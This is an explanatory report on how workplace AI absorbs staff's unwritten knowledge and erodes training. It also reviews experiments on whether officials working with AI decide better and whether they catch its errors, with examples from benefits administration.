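Agencies once had to send an analyst to interview staff for weeks to capture their unwritten knowledge. Ordinary work now records much of this knowledge. Software transcribes meetings, caseworkers type notes into shared systems, and anyone who corrects an AI system's draft leaves behind both the draft and a better version.

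*Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) follows one such correction. A support worker replaces an AI assistant's unsuitable reply with one that grants a hardship exception, and the system logs both replies. A quality team approves the new reply as a model answer, which the assistant can then retrieve for similar cases. The company can also use the two replies to train a later version of the assistant. The worker may never have explained why she made the exception.

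This costs the employer little, but the knowledge becomes harder to remove at each step. If a court ruled that Peter's treatment of hardship was unlawful, his agency could delete a stored example but couldn't reliably remove its influence from a model already trained on it. Ekelhart and colleagues propose that systems record who contributed each item, and what became of it, as they store it. They mainly want a fair settlement between employers and departing workers, but an agency would need the same record to trace decisions affected by a bad correction.

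Some corrections will be bad, because unwritten practice can itself be bad. The Dutch grants officers who gave a girl less because she could sew were also using unwritten knowledge, and a system that learned from their decisions would have learned to do the same.

Companies can buy knowledge that ordinary work doesn't supply. According to Rutgers University, a 2026 study by Robert Wolfe and Aayushi Dangol examined how firms that collect data from experts to train AI view the future of expert work. Ganuthula and Balaraman (2025) describe a dilemma in which the more implicit knowledge experts put into AI systems, the sooner those systems may automate their work.

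People can choose what to leave out of the record. An official who knows that software is transcribing the meeting can wait until she is in the corridor to talk about the minister's real motives. Some omissions are proper, such as leaving out a neighbour's unproven suspicion about a family, but others protect the person who makes them. Cullen, Li and Li (2025), in *Labor as Capital*, found that more than 80% of the American workers they surveyed had know-how about clients or project management that went beyond their employers' documents and training.

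They also tested what happens when workers learn how AI systems acquire unwritten knowledge. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* describes the 2026 version of the experiment, which had 971 participants. Half watched a video explaining that AI can learn from records of workers' behaviour, including the participants' own survey answers. The rest watched a similar video without that information. Among those who were told how AI can learn, 41% turned down a $10 bonus for sharing their past answers, compared with 25% of the others.

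These were people on a survey website deciding whether to sell survey answers, so the percentages are a poor guide to what caseworkers would do. But caseworkers could have the same motive for withholding knowledge. In Cullen and colleagues' model, workers hold back knowledge now because sharing it would weaken their bargaining position later. An official with a secure post has less reason to do this, unless her agency is cutting jobs. Most participants wanted the right to sell their own data, but in the model this right could leave workers worse off, because each sale makes the employer less dependent on the other workers. Collective bargaining over the data avoids this problem and may be easier to arrange in a public service where most staff already belong to a union.

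AI systems can therefore acquire some tacit knowledge easily, especially skill that shows in recorded work, while knowledge that people want to keep off the record remains hard to acquire. But even if all three premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because the people who have the knowledge needn't be the ones who direct or verify the work. Peter could answer the agent's question about Anna's employer and have no say in what it did with the answer. The designers of the Dutch student-grant system directed the work without knowing the applicants. The Institute for Government expects policy officials increasingly to add knowledge that a language model cannot have, such as knowledge from front-line work. An official could do that as a supervisor or merely as a source. An agency has a reason to keep people with tacit knowledge available, but it still decides how much authority they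 have.

### Three paths

An office's stock of unwritten knowledge changes as staff learn new things, the AI system absorbs some of them, and people leave. Suppose, for illustration, that staff learn n useful things a year that nobody writes down. Each year a share c of the unwritten stock passes into the AI system and a share d disappears with departing staff. The stock settles where gains equal losses, at

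n / (c + d).

If staff learn 40 things a year, and each year the system absorbs 25% of their stock of unwritten knowledge and departures remove 15%, the stock settles at 100 items. At that level, 25 items pass into the system each year and 15 are lost.

On one path, knowledge passes into the systems and the human role shrinks. If better recording raises the share that the system absorbs to 65%, the stock of knowledge that only staff hold falls by half, to 50. The agency then has less reason to pay for their attention. Peter might go from checking every claim to answering an occasional question about a local employer.

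This path may reduce the supply of new knowledge it depends on. The most skilled support workers in *Generative AI at Work* followed the assistant's suggestions more closely over time, although this slightly lowered the quality of their conversations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that later versions of the assistant may be worse at solving new problems if the best workers contribute fewer original answers. Captured knowledge also goes out of date. If Anna's employer stops paying extra in flu season, an agent will keep excluding her January overtime until somebody notices.

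On another path, people keep renewing their knowledge and the division of labour lasts. The stock of 100 stays the same size while its contents change. This is most likely where conditions change quickly and staff encounter the changes directly, as when a new kind of fraud appears or a large employer closes. Corbett and colleagues suggest ways to support this, including mixing "old hands" with newer staff and having people from different organisations share an office for part of a project. They also suggest keeping key documents in an online collection that staff can search and edit, like Wikipedia. That would help colleagues learn from one another, but it would also make the knowledge easier for an AI system to absorb.

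Renewing unwritten knowledge costs money because staff gain it through slow work such as home visits and calls to employers. An agency that cuts this work to save time also reduces how much its staff learn.

On the third path, knowledge is lost to both the staff and the system. Suppose the share lost through departures rises to 35% and staff learn only 20 new things a year, while the system still absorbs 25% of the stock. The stock falls to about 33, so the system gains only about eight items a year, compared with 25 at the start.

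Agencies were losing institutional memory before they had AI. In a talk summarised by the Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP) at Cambridge, Grube listed four causes from earlier research: high staff turnover, constantly changing IT systems, frequent reorganisation, and rewarding management skills over knowledge. AI could add a fifth by taking over the work through which junior staff learn.

Knowledge in one office may take all three paths. Skill at spotting forged payslips passes into the software, staff keep up their knowledge of local employers, and the reason for an odd exemption in the 2009 guidance is lost when the woman who drafted it retires.

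### Losing the work that teaches

*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models how this loss could happen. Novices do routine tasks for experts and accept lower pay because they learn by watching. When novices become experts, their skill comes from either the best expert they have observed or their own idea, whichever is better. Machines that do the routine tasks save the experts money, but the next generation then observes fewer experts. The market automates too much because today's experts get the savings and later generations bear most of the loss.

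Ide estimates that automating 5% of entry-level tasks would lower long-run growth in US output per person by about 0.05 percentage points a year, and automating 30% by about 0.35 points. These rough calculations leave out some effects, such as any boost that AI gives to innovation. Ide also assumes that all routine tasks teach something, but the Dutch clerks who typed in application forms may have learned little from it. Reading several hundred letters from claimants probably teaches a junior official a good deal about irregular work and why people miss deadlines.

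The employment research that Ide cites is consistent with the model. After generative AI arrived, employment fell by about 13% among early-career workers in the most exposed occupations, while it held steady or grew among older workers in the same roles. The research did not measure knowledge, and it covered the wider economy, not government in particular.

The Institute for Government sees the same difficulty in policy work. Language models make expertise more valuable, because someone has to spot their plausible errors. But the models are best at gathering and summarising evidence, the work from which junior officials have usually gained their first expertise.

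An AI assistant could supply some of the knowledge that juniors no longer learn from experts. In Ide's model, such help partly makes up for the loss, but it also gives juniors less reason to learn for themselves.

### Verifiers who have never done the job

Losing this knowledge also weakens verification. If a worker can check only what she could have solved herself, as Xu and colleagues assume, an office that stops training people to decide claims will eventually run out of people who can check an agent's decisions.

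The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described a similar problem among operators of industrial processes in *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to monitor the system and take over if it fails. To take over, the operator needs practice in controlling the process and enough understanding of it to diagnose the fault. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots. Skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. *AI and the ironies of automation* applies this point to people who check the output of language models.

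Bainbridge also noted that the people then monitoring automated plants had previously run them by hand, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills. The same caution applies to evidence about human checking today. Peter spent years deciding claims before he began to approve an agent's decisions. If he catches 60% of its errors, that is weak evidence of how many his successor will catch if she has never decided claims herself.

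Her argument about physical skills may not transfer fully to reading files, and more recent evidence on loss of skill is mixed. Ide cites research by Matthew Beane showing that junior professionals' practical skills declined after automated tools became widespread in finance and surgical robots became widespread in medicine. By contrast, the support workers whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied still resolved more problems an hour during outages of the assistant than they had before its introduction. The effect was strongest among those who had followed its suggestions most closely.

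The support workers still handled every conversation themselves, so they got practice as well as help. An official who only approves an agent's decisions gets much less practice. An AI assistant might therefore make Peter better at his job while an AI agent makes him worse, even if both use the same model. But the outages show only what workers retained over the medium term, and can't rule out a slower decline over a career.

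The Institute for Government suggests that the civil service could either reserve some basic tasks for junior officials or train them differently, through apprenticeships with senior colleagues or early postings to the front line. It recommends starting with reserved tasks, which are easier to introduce, while testing the alternatives. Either approach will look wasteful in the annual accounts. It is hard to justify having a trainee spend forty minutes on a claim that an agent can settle for pennies. The benefit may come ten years later, when the former trainee notices that the agent is wrong.

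An agency that saves the money may not notice the damage, because checkers who can no longer recognise errors will report none, just as they would if the work were correct. Yin and colleagues propose planting errors to keep checkers attentive. This would also show whether checkers still know enough to do the job.

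## Experiments on joint work: do people and AI do better together?

An office can test how well Peter works with an AI system by giving them old claims whose correct outcomes it already knows. Suppose that Peter alone decides 60 of 100 claims correctly, the system alone decides 85 correctly, and Peter with the system's advice decides 75 correctly. The advice helps Peter get 15 more claims right, but the office would get another ten right by using the system alone.

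Researchers judge such results by two standards that people often confuse. Augmentation means that a person does better with AI than without it. Complementarity means that the two together do better than either does alone. Peter's result shows augmentation but not complementarity. If the law requires a person to decide, the office can use augmentation to decide whether to give Peter the system. If the office could let the system decide alone, only complementarity would justify keeping Peter involved on grounds of accuracy.

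Peter lowers the score because he often overrules the system when it is right. Suppose he would have been right about 10 of the 15 claims it gets wrong. That helps only if he can tell when to trust the system. If he always could, they would get 95 right together. Instead, he overrules it on 20 claims, correcting 5 errors and spoiling 15 correct answers, so they get 75 right (85 + 5 − 15).

### Hundreds of experiments, pooled

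Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary) higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever scored better alone, the people or the AI. The losses came in tasks that involved making a decision, and results were significantly better in tasks that involved creating content.

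It also mattered whether the person or the AI was better at the task alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which discusses the same analysis, reports that the pair beat the person alone by 0.46 when the person was stronger, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was stronger. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to keep pairing people with better systems, because as AI improves, it becomes the stronger partner on more tasks.

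Most of those experiments tested older kinds of AI, not language models. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI only in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the figures. They found the same pattern across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

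The shortfall of 0.35 is the less certain figure. It rests on only 171 comparisons, because few experiments test the AI by itself. It is also probably somewhat overstated, because picking the better of two measured scores tends to favour one that was raised by chance. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the models it covers are old.

Results were better by both standards when people and AI divided the work. For example, Peter could ring employers and the system could apply the regulations to what he learned, instead of both judging the whole claim. But experiments that divided the work may have differed from the rest in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat the benefit of dividing the work as a hypothesis to test.

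### Better models, the same grades

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, December 2025) tested how joint work changes as models improve. The experiment randomly assigned over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers to work with one of 13 language models or without AI. Most came from a website that recruits research participants, and nearly 80% had at least three years' experience in their field. The tasks took about 26 minutes on average. One asked managers to choose a steel supplier for a bid on a government contract, and another asked analysts whether a shop's new checkout page had really worked better. Experienced professionals graded the results out of 7. Participants earned $15 a task, and another $15 if the grade was 5 or higher.

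Having any model raised the average grade by 0.6 points. It also raised basic pay per minute by 81%, though people who finished very quickly strongly influence that figure. The average time fell by only about two minutes, which could be due to chance. Gains in pay per minute were smaller on tasks that required other software, such as drawing up a project chart in a spreadsheet.

For the tasks that needed no other software, Merali also had the graders mark what the models produced without any human help.

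| Average grade out of 7 | Weaker models | Strongest models |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Model alone | 3.3–3.7 | 5.0–6.0 |
| Person with model | about 4.3 | about 4.3 |

The grades of models working alone rose by about half a point (0.51) for each tenfold increase in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. The grades of people using the models stayed flat at about 4.35. People improved on the weaker models' work, but with the strongest models they handed in worse work than the model produced alone.

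Merali's introduction explains this by saying that people work to a fixed standard and stop once the result seems good enough. The pay encouraged this, since a score of 7 earned no more than a 5 and finishing sooner meant more money per hour. But a fixed standard doesn't easily explain why work with the best models got worse. Someone who wanted only a good-enough report could have submitted a 6-point draft unchanged and collected the bonus. Merali later suggests instead that people pull a draft back towards their own level. They might, for instance, cut a sound point because they don't see why it matters.

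Another possibility is that participants never saw a draft that would have scored 6. Someone who pasted in half of the task, or asked only for an outline, would have got less than the model could produce from the full instructions. Merali compares average grades rather than each person's first draft with their submission, so the experiment can't separate these explanations.

Chance alone is a less likely explanation. The estimate for assisted work ranges from a loss to a gain of about 0.3 points per tenfold increase in compute. Stronger models may therefore have helped people a little, but the gap between this trend and the trend for models working alone is larger than chance would easily produce. Another calculation in the paper shows assisted grades rising with the model's release date, but its baseline is people without AI, so it mixes the benefit of a better model with the benefit of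 having one at all.

### Caseworkers with a nearly perfect adviser

People may also give good advice too little weight. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues in which AI predictions failed to improve radiologists' average performance for this reason. A multiple-choice test is a good way to look for this problem because accepting a correct answer takes hardly any effort.

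*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with 125 nonprofit caseworkers in Los Angeles who help people apply for food stamps. They aren't public employees and don't decide claims, but they have to know the same rules as the officials who do. Each answered 45 difficult questions, such as whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. A control group worked alone, and the rest saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers fixed the suggestions in advance, so they knew how many were right.

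| Suggestions that were correct | Caseworkers' correct answers |
|---|---|
| No suggestions | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

The best suggestions helped caseworkers a great deal, but they still did far worse than if they had copied the chatbot's answers. On hard questions, even perfect suggestions raised their accuracy only from 22% to 65%. A desire to save effort can't explain this, because copying was the easiest option. The caseworkers seem not to have known how good the chatbot was. Their estimates of its accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy, and they followed it about as often when it was poor as when it was excellent. They also accepted some wrong suggestions on questions they could probably have answered themselves. Inattention may account for part of the shortfall, since 37% of participants failed a check on whether they had read an instruction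 carefully.

Food-benefit chatbots are not yet this accurate. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* tests models alone on 459 questions about the food-stamp programme, and the best, Claude Opus 5, answers about 77% correctly. The real chatbot that inspired the Los Angeles trial got 85% of the trial's questions right. The 80–93% row is therefore more realistic, and in that row caseworkers lost less by not copying the chatbot's answers. Caseworkers also may not keep using a useful tool. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* notes that use of the real chatbot tended to decline during a 14-week pilot.

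These two trials suggest that giving officials a stronger model may speed up drafting without improving the final letters. An agency could check this by having someone grade drafts before and after officials edit them. It could then tell officials not to edit the kinds of draft that editing makes worse. Officials might also improve letters more by putting what they know into the model's instructions than by rewriting its drafts, though neither trial tested this.

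### Public employees on real files

*Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial at Colorado's labour department in which the person was the stronger partner. When someone resigns and then claims unemployment benefits, the adjudicator deciding the claim often has to send further questions to the claimant or the employer. An AI assistant helped eight adjudicators write these questionnaires by suggesting topics and drafting questions, which they could edit. The adjudicators worked through 200 old claims, alternating between weeks with and without the assistant. Six senior and quality-assurance staff then compared the questionnaires without knowing who or what had written them.

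The assistant saved an average of four seconds a draft, which could easily be chance, and made no measurable difference to average quality. Reviewers preferred both the assisted drafts and the adjudicators' unaided drafts to those the model wrote alone. Because adjudicators did no measurably better with the assistant than without it, the trial found neither augmentation nor complementarity. The model was small because claimants' data had to stay on the agency's own systems. A stronger model might have done better, but other agencies with confidential files will face the same restriction.

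This trial also shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Reviewers tended to prefer the model's drafts to the questionnaires staff had originally sent, by 54% to 31%, and all eight adjudicators called the tool useful. An agency that knew only these two results would probably have bought it. But reviewers also preferred the questionnaires that adjudicators wrote without AI during the trial to the original ones, by 56% to 26%. These adjudicators may have been better than average, had more time, or taken more care because they were in a trial.

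Two adjudicators did improve with the assistant, enough to catch up with their colleagues. They were the ones who said that it often raised topics they would have missed. Two people are too few to draw a conclusion from, but if the effect is real, the assistant would make a claimant's chances depend less on which adjudicator handles the case.

Of these trials, the one closest to policy drafting took place at the Central Bank of Ireland. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 143 staff volunteers, who each chose one of two tasks. Some answered questions about an insurance company's long financial report. With AI, their answers scored 17% higher and their self-reported time fell from 50 minutes to 33. Others analysed a large set of insurance data. With AI, they scored 12% lower and were no faster.

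Results also varied within the document task. AI helped when the answer was in one section of the report, but people using it did worse when they had to gather information from across the document, as policy officials often do. The tools used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Newer models are much better at long documents and data, so the tasks where AI helps and those where it hurts have probably changed. The trial did not test the AI alone, so it can show augmentation (people do better with AI than without it) but not complementarity (people with AI do better than either alone).

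### When the AI can act

In these trials, the AI answered or drafted, and a person finished the work. Ju and Aral (2026), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, instead studied people working with an AI agent. They asked 2,234 people to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Each worked for 40 minutes in a shared online workspace, either with another person or with an agent based on GPT-4o. The agent could write and edit text, choose or generate images, and send messages, but only the person could submit an advertisement. Participants were not told until afterwards whether their partner was human, but nearly everyone with an agent guessed correctly.

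People working with an agent wrote less and gave more instructions than people working with another person. They made 73% fewer edits to the text themselves and sent 56% more messages, with a larger share about the task and a smaller share of pleasantries. The agent wrote 58% of the text, compared with 50% for a partner in a human pair. Its share rose further after people praised its work, so they seem to have handed over more as they discovered what it could do. This is direct evidence that people moved from doing the work to directing it, at least over 40 minutes.

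Output per person was 50% higher in teams of one person and an agent than in human pairs, so each agent team produced about three quarters as many advertisements as a pair did. Independent raters gave the agent teams higher marks for text and lower marks for images, and the agent teams' texts were more alike. In early 2025, Ju and Aral ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where people saw them nearly five million times. Advertisements from the two kinds of team did equally well in clicks and in cost per click. The experiment shows that an agent can do a good part of a second person's work on a task like this. It can't show whether the teams achieved augmentation or complementarity, because it didn't test a person or an agent working alone.

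A trial in IT administration is closer to office work. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025), administrators reviewed the rules that control who may sign in to an organisation's systems. Those with a purpose-built agent were 48% more accurate and 43% faster. The paper suggests that they spent less effort searching and more validating and deciding, which would be a move towards verification, but this is an interpretation of the faster times.

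### From short tests to public decisions

Tests this brief and well defined are typical. Over 70% of the experiments reviewed in del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues' *AI and jobs* (2025) used simple tasks with clear goals. Productivity gains were about 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in the field, so an agency should expect smaller gains than those in controlled trials. According to the review, some gains for weaker workers may also come from "passive pasting", in which people submit the AI's output unchanged. Their scores then measure the model's performance and show little about joint work.

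Officials in public agencies seem likely to have the same trouble judging how accurate their AI adviser is. The Los Angeles caseworkers were answering questions based on real mistakes in the food-stamp programme, and most officials would have no better way of knowing how accurate a new tool was. Officials will probably also shift from writing to instructing, because that shift follows from working with an AI that can act.

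The size of the gains is much less likely to transfer. A food-stamp question in the trial took under 40 seconds, whereas a disputed unemployment claim can go back and forth for weeks. One good question at the start might save a round of letters, but claims were not followed far enough in the Colorado trial to show whether it does. A small mistake early in a case can also affect every later step, and a test made of separate questions would miss this.

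Political work is also harder to score. Graders can agree on whether a memo picked the right steel supplier, but two fair-minded readers with different politics might grade a briefing on rent controls differently. The briefing also has to suit a particular minister, survive a hostile committee and take account of a promise to a coalition partner. An official's changes could lower an expert's grade for the document and still make it more useful. The fall in quality that Merali measured may therefore overstate the harm that officials do when they edit political work.

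Claimants can also appeal, so Peter might copy an excellent answer, score full marks in an experiment, and still be unable to explain the decision to a tribunal a year later. The Colorado design, with real claims, alternating weeks and blind reviewers, could measure this if researchers used it on live claims and followed them through to the last appeal, though the agency would probably be using a different model by the time the results came in.

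## Experiments on checking: do people catch the machine's errors?

An agency that lets an AI agent decide claims may want Peter only to catch the agent's mistakes. This takes several steps. When the agent proposes to refuse Anna because her earnings average £360, Peter first has to notice that something may be wrong. He then needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent, such as a phone call to her employer. He has to judge whether that evidence means the refusal is wrong. Finally, he has to overrule the agent, which may mean writing a justification and telling his manager why he is behind with the queue.

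Peter can fail at any of these steps. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* separates errors of commission, in which someone follows wrong advice despite contrary information, from errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because the AI didn't prompt them. If the agent's proposal never mentions overtime, Peter may make an error of omission without doubting the proposal at all. If he does have doubts, he may check only by asking the agent, which repeats the average. He may ring the employer but then misread the rule. He may even conclude that the refusal is wrong but approve it anyway, because the last colleague who overruled the agent had an unpleasant meeting about it.

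Even a fairly reliable checker can leave many errors uncorrected this way. If Peter succeeds at each of the four steps 80% of the time, he corrects 41% of the errors (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Training that made him notice every possible error would raise this only to 51%.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) similarly distinguishes between scepticism, verification and reliance, and between trying to verify an answer and succeeding. Nearly all the experiments it reviews measured reliance, meaning whether the answer affected what people decided, and far fewer measured the earlier steps. An experiment that measures only reliance can show that people accepted a wrong answer, but not which step failed.

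### Does a machine's advice count for more than a person's?

The best-known experiments on this question in public administration come from the Netherlands. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) asked people to imagine they sat on a school board. The school had three new teachers on trial and could keep only two. For each teacher, participants saw a short written evaluation by a personnel officer and a score from 1 to 10 predicting future performance. Some participants read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the score, and the others read that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95% accurate.

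The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose whether to believe the score or the evaluation. The first two studies used members of the public, who can sit on Dutch school boards, and the third used civil servants.

| | Participants | Followed the algorithm's score | Followed the consultants' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 605 members of the public | 11.5% | 11.9% |
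| Study 2 | 904 members of the public | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| Study 3 | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Automation bias usually means following a machine's advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for a narrower version, in which people follow a machine more than they follow a human expert giving the same advice. They found no sign of this in any of their three studies. The differences in the first two were small and could easily be due to chance, and in the third, civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less than they followed the consultants.

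The civil servants answered in February 2021, soon after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch tax officials had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Among the 498 who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap was smaller (6.9% against 8.8%) and could be due to chance. The scandal therefore probably explains at least part of the civil servants' distrust.

These results leave open whether advice affects people's decisions, because every group saw scores. Suppose that seeing a low score makes five people in every hundred dismiss a teacher they would otherwise have kept, whoever produced the score. Both columns of the table would be five points higher than without any score, but there would still be no difference between them.

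The task was also easier than Peter's. The contrary evidence was in the same table as the score, so participants didn't have to notice a problem or look for anything. In each group, between 77% and 89% of participants dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation. People can evidently overrule a number when they can see good evidence against it. But Peter sees only a proposed refusal, and he would have to phone someone to get the evidence against it.

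Medical experiments show more directly that wrong advice can make people's judgments worse. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made participants less accurate than they were at baseline. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

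### Advice that fits what people already think

Officials may also follow advice more readily when it fits what they already believe, including stereotypes, a pattern called selective adherence. To test this, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave the lowest-scoring teacher in study 2 either a typical Dutch surname or a Moroccan one, El Amrani. Among the 792 participants of Dutch descent, 12.3% dismissed her when she had the Moroccan name and 8.6% when she had the Dutch one.

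This evidence is suggestive but not strong, because the difference passes the usual statistical threshold only on a one-sided test, which counts differences in the predicted direction alone. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had registered the prediction beforehand, which makes the one-sided test more defensible. The algorithm also didn't make the bias worse. The gap between the two names was one point when the score came from the algorithm and nearly seven when it came from consultants, although the difference between those gaps could be due to chance.

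The civil servants in study 3, by contrast, were less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan name (5.0% against 8.3%). Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them alert to discrimination. They also accept that civil servants answering a government-linked survey may have known which answer would look bad. On either explanation, officials might not respond the same way years after the scandal.

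Professional instinct can have a similar effect. In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen showed 124 Dutch police officers up to three crime scenarios each, with a map marking two places where they could try to intercept the suspects. A mock AI system recommended one of the places. The researchers knew from earlier interviews which place officers would favour. For instance, officers expect robbers to head for the motorway after a cash-machine robbery.

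Officers trusted the recommendation slightly more when it matched this instinct, with average trust of about 5.3 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.9 when it didn't. Those who trusted it more were more likely to follow it. Because officers still placed moderate trust in advice that went against their instincts, Selten and colleagues' conclusion that police officers trust only advice that confirms what they already think seems too strong.

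There was no right answer about where the suspects went, so we can't tell from the experiment whether instinct protected officers from bad advice or made them doubt good advice. But an official who checks this way, questioning only what surprises him, will miss the errors he would have made himself. Many of an agent's errors may be of this kind if it has learned from the office's past decisions.

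### Overseers who knew about the bias

In an experiment for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, some participants knew in advance what was wrong with the AI. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a trust game with money, and participants earned more if they chose applicants who had done well.

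Some participants decided alone, while others received advice from either a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, which in effect did the first step of the check for them.

Participants given the generic AI followed it as often as others followed the fair one. Neither group followed its AI closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. This weak influence still changed the overall results. People deciding alone somewhat favoured women, people with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and people with the generic AI discriminated against women. The generic AI also pushed choices against Italians. Officials who often disagree with a biased system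 may still pass on some of its bias, which could affect many people over thousands of decisions.

The payments may have contributed to this, because most participants would have earned more by always following either AI, even when its advice was discriminatory. An agency that judges its staff only on speed or accuracy could create the same incentive. In a University of Washington hiring experiment, participants' choices also mirrored the biased suggestions they saw when they picked three of five candidates to interview, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*.

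Gaudeul and colleagues also interviewed 13 of their participants. These professionals saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and they complained that they never learned whether their decisions had been right. A sample of 13 volunteers can't show how common these views are, but their answers may explain why someone would recognise an error and still let it through.

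Fear of blame may be another reason. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) suggests that people sometimes defer to a language model to avoid responsibility for errors. Peter can blame the agent if he approves a wrong refusal, but not if he overrules a correct one.

### When the error is in fluent text

The Dutch and Joint Research Centre experiments tested scores, grades and map locations. Language models present checkers with a different problem, so the warning from Rystrøm and colleagues about overly broad conclusions applies here. A score of 4 beside a glowing evaluation looks odd, but a false sentence in a well-written summary may look like all the others. *GhostCite* (2026) explains that invented academic references are hard to spot because references follow a rigid format, so a model can combine plausible names and journals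 into one that looks exactly like a real one. If an agent's draft cites a tribunal ruling, Peter has to look it up and read it to find out whether it exists and supports the decision.

Surveys differ on how often people check AI output. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), and about 75% of those who answered the question said they checked at least sometimes. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites one survey in which fewer than a third of users verified AI content and another in which 66% of employees trusted a model's output without checking. The surveys asked different questions, which may explain much of the gap. For example, someone who checks one answer in twenty could truthfully report checking sometimes in one survey and usually not checking in another.

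Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, tested how well people check an AI's work once they look at evidence. They asked 162 people to judge claims that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife research, such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the claims were wrong but plausible, such as one that placed a Scottish study in Canada. To check the claims, participants had the full article, its three most relevant paragraphs, or an explanation they believed came from a different AI that had checked the claim.

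| | Full article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per answer | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Errors caught (calculated from the two rows above) | about 74% | about 81% | about 41% |

People given explanations were fastest, but they accepted nearly every answer. They were almost always right about the correct answers but missed more than half of the wrong ones, and they were no less confident in their judgements than the other participants. An agency that looked only at the share of correct judgements, where the differences could be chance, might choose explanations for their speed.

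The three paragraphs may leave out something that matters, although they look like a good compromise. When an answer was a list or a summary, people given the full article tended to do best, but their lead over those given the paragraphs could be due to chance. An official checking a summary of a hundred-page case file may therefore need the whole file.

Peter would probably catch a smaller share of errors than the participants with the full article did. Irons and colleagues counted only articles for which people had opened the evidence, and participants had no task except checking. However, the participants were members of the public reading about unfamiliar animals, and an experienced official would know more about his files.

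### One error in a hundred

Errors were also far more common in these experiments than they would be with a good agent. In both the radiology and the wildlife experiments, about 30% of the answers used to test people were wrong. Suppose instead that Peter checks 1,000 of an agent's decisions, 1% of which are wrong, and finds half of the errors. He corrects five and approves the other five. His 1,000 checks raise the share of correct decisions from 99% to 99.5%.

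If Peter checks 40 decisions a day, this takes him five weeks, and he finds one error a week. The agent is right in nearly every case he sees, so he learns to expect it to be right. He never hears about the five errors he missed unless the claimants appeal, so it looks to him as if the agent is wrong only 0.5% of the time and he catches every error. An agency that used his corrections to measure the agent's error rate would underestimate it by half.

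Rare errors also make Peter's objections less believable. If he wrongly challenges 2% of the correct decisions, or about 20 of the 990, he raises 25 objections and only five are right. If 30% of the decisions were wrong and he was just as careful, he would raise 164 objections and be right about 150 of them. His skill is the same in both cases, but with the better agent he and his manager learn that his objections are usually wrong. They may reasonably conclude that he should object less.

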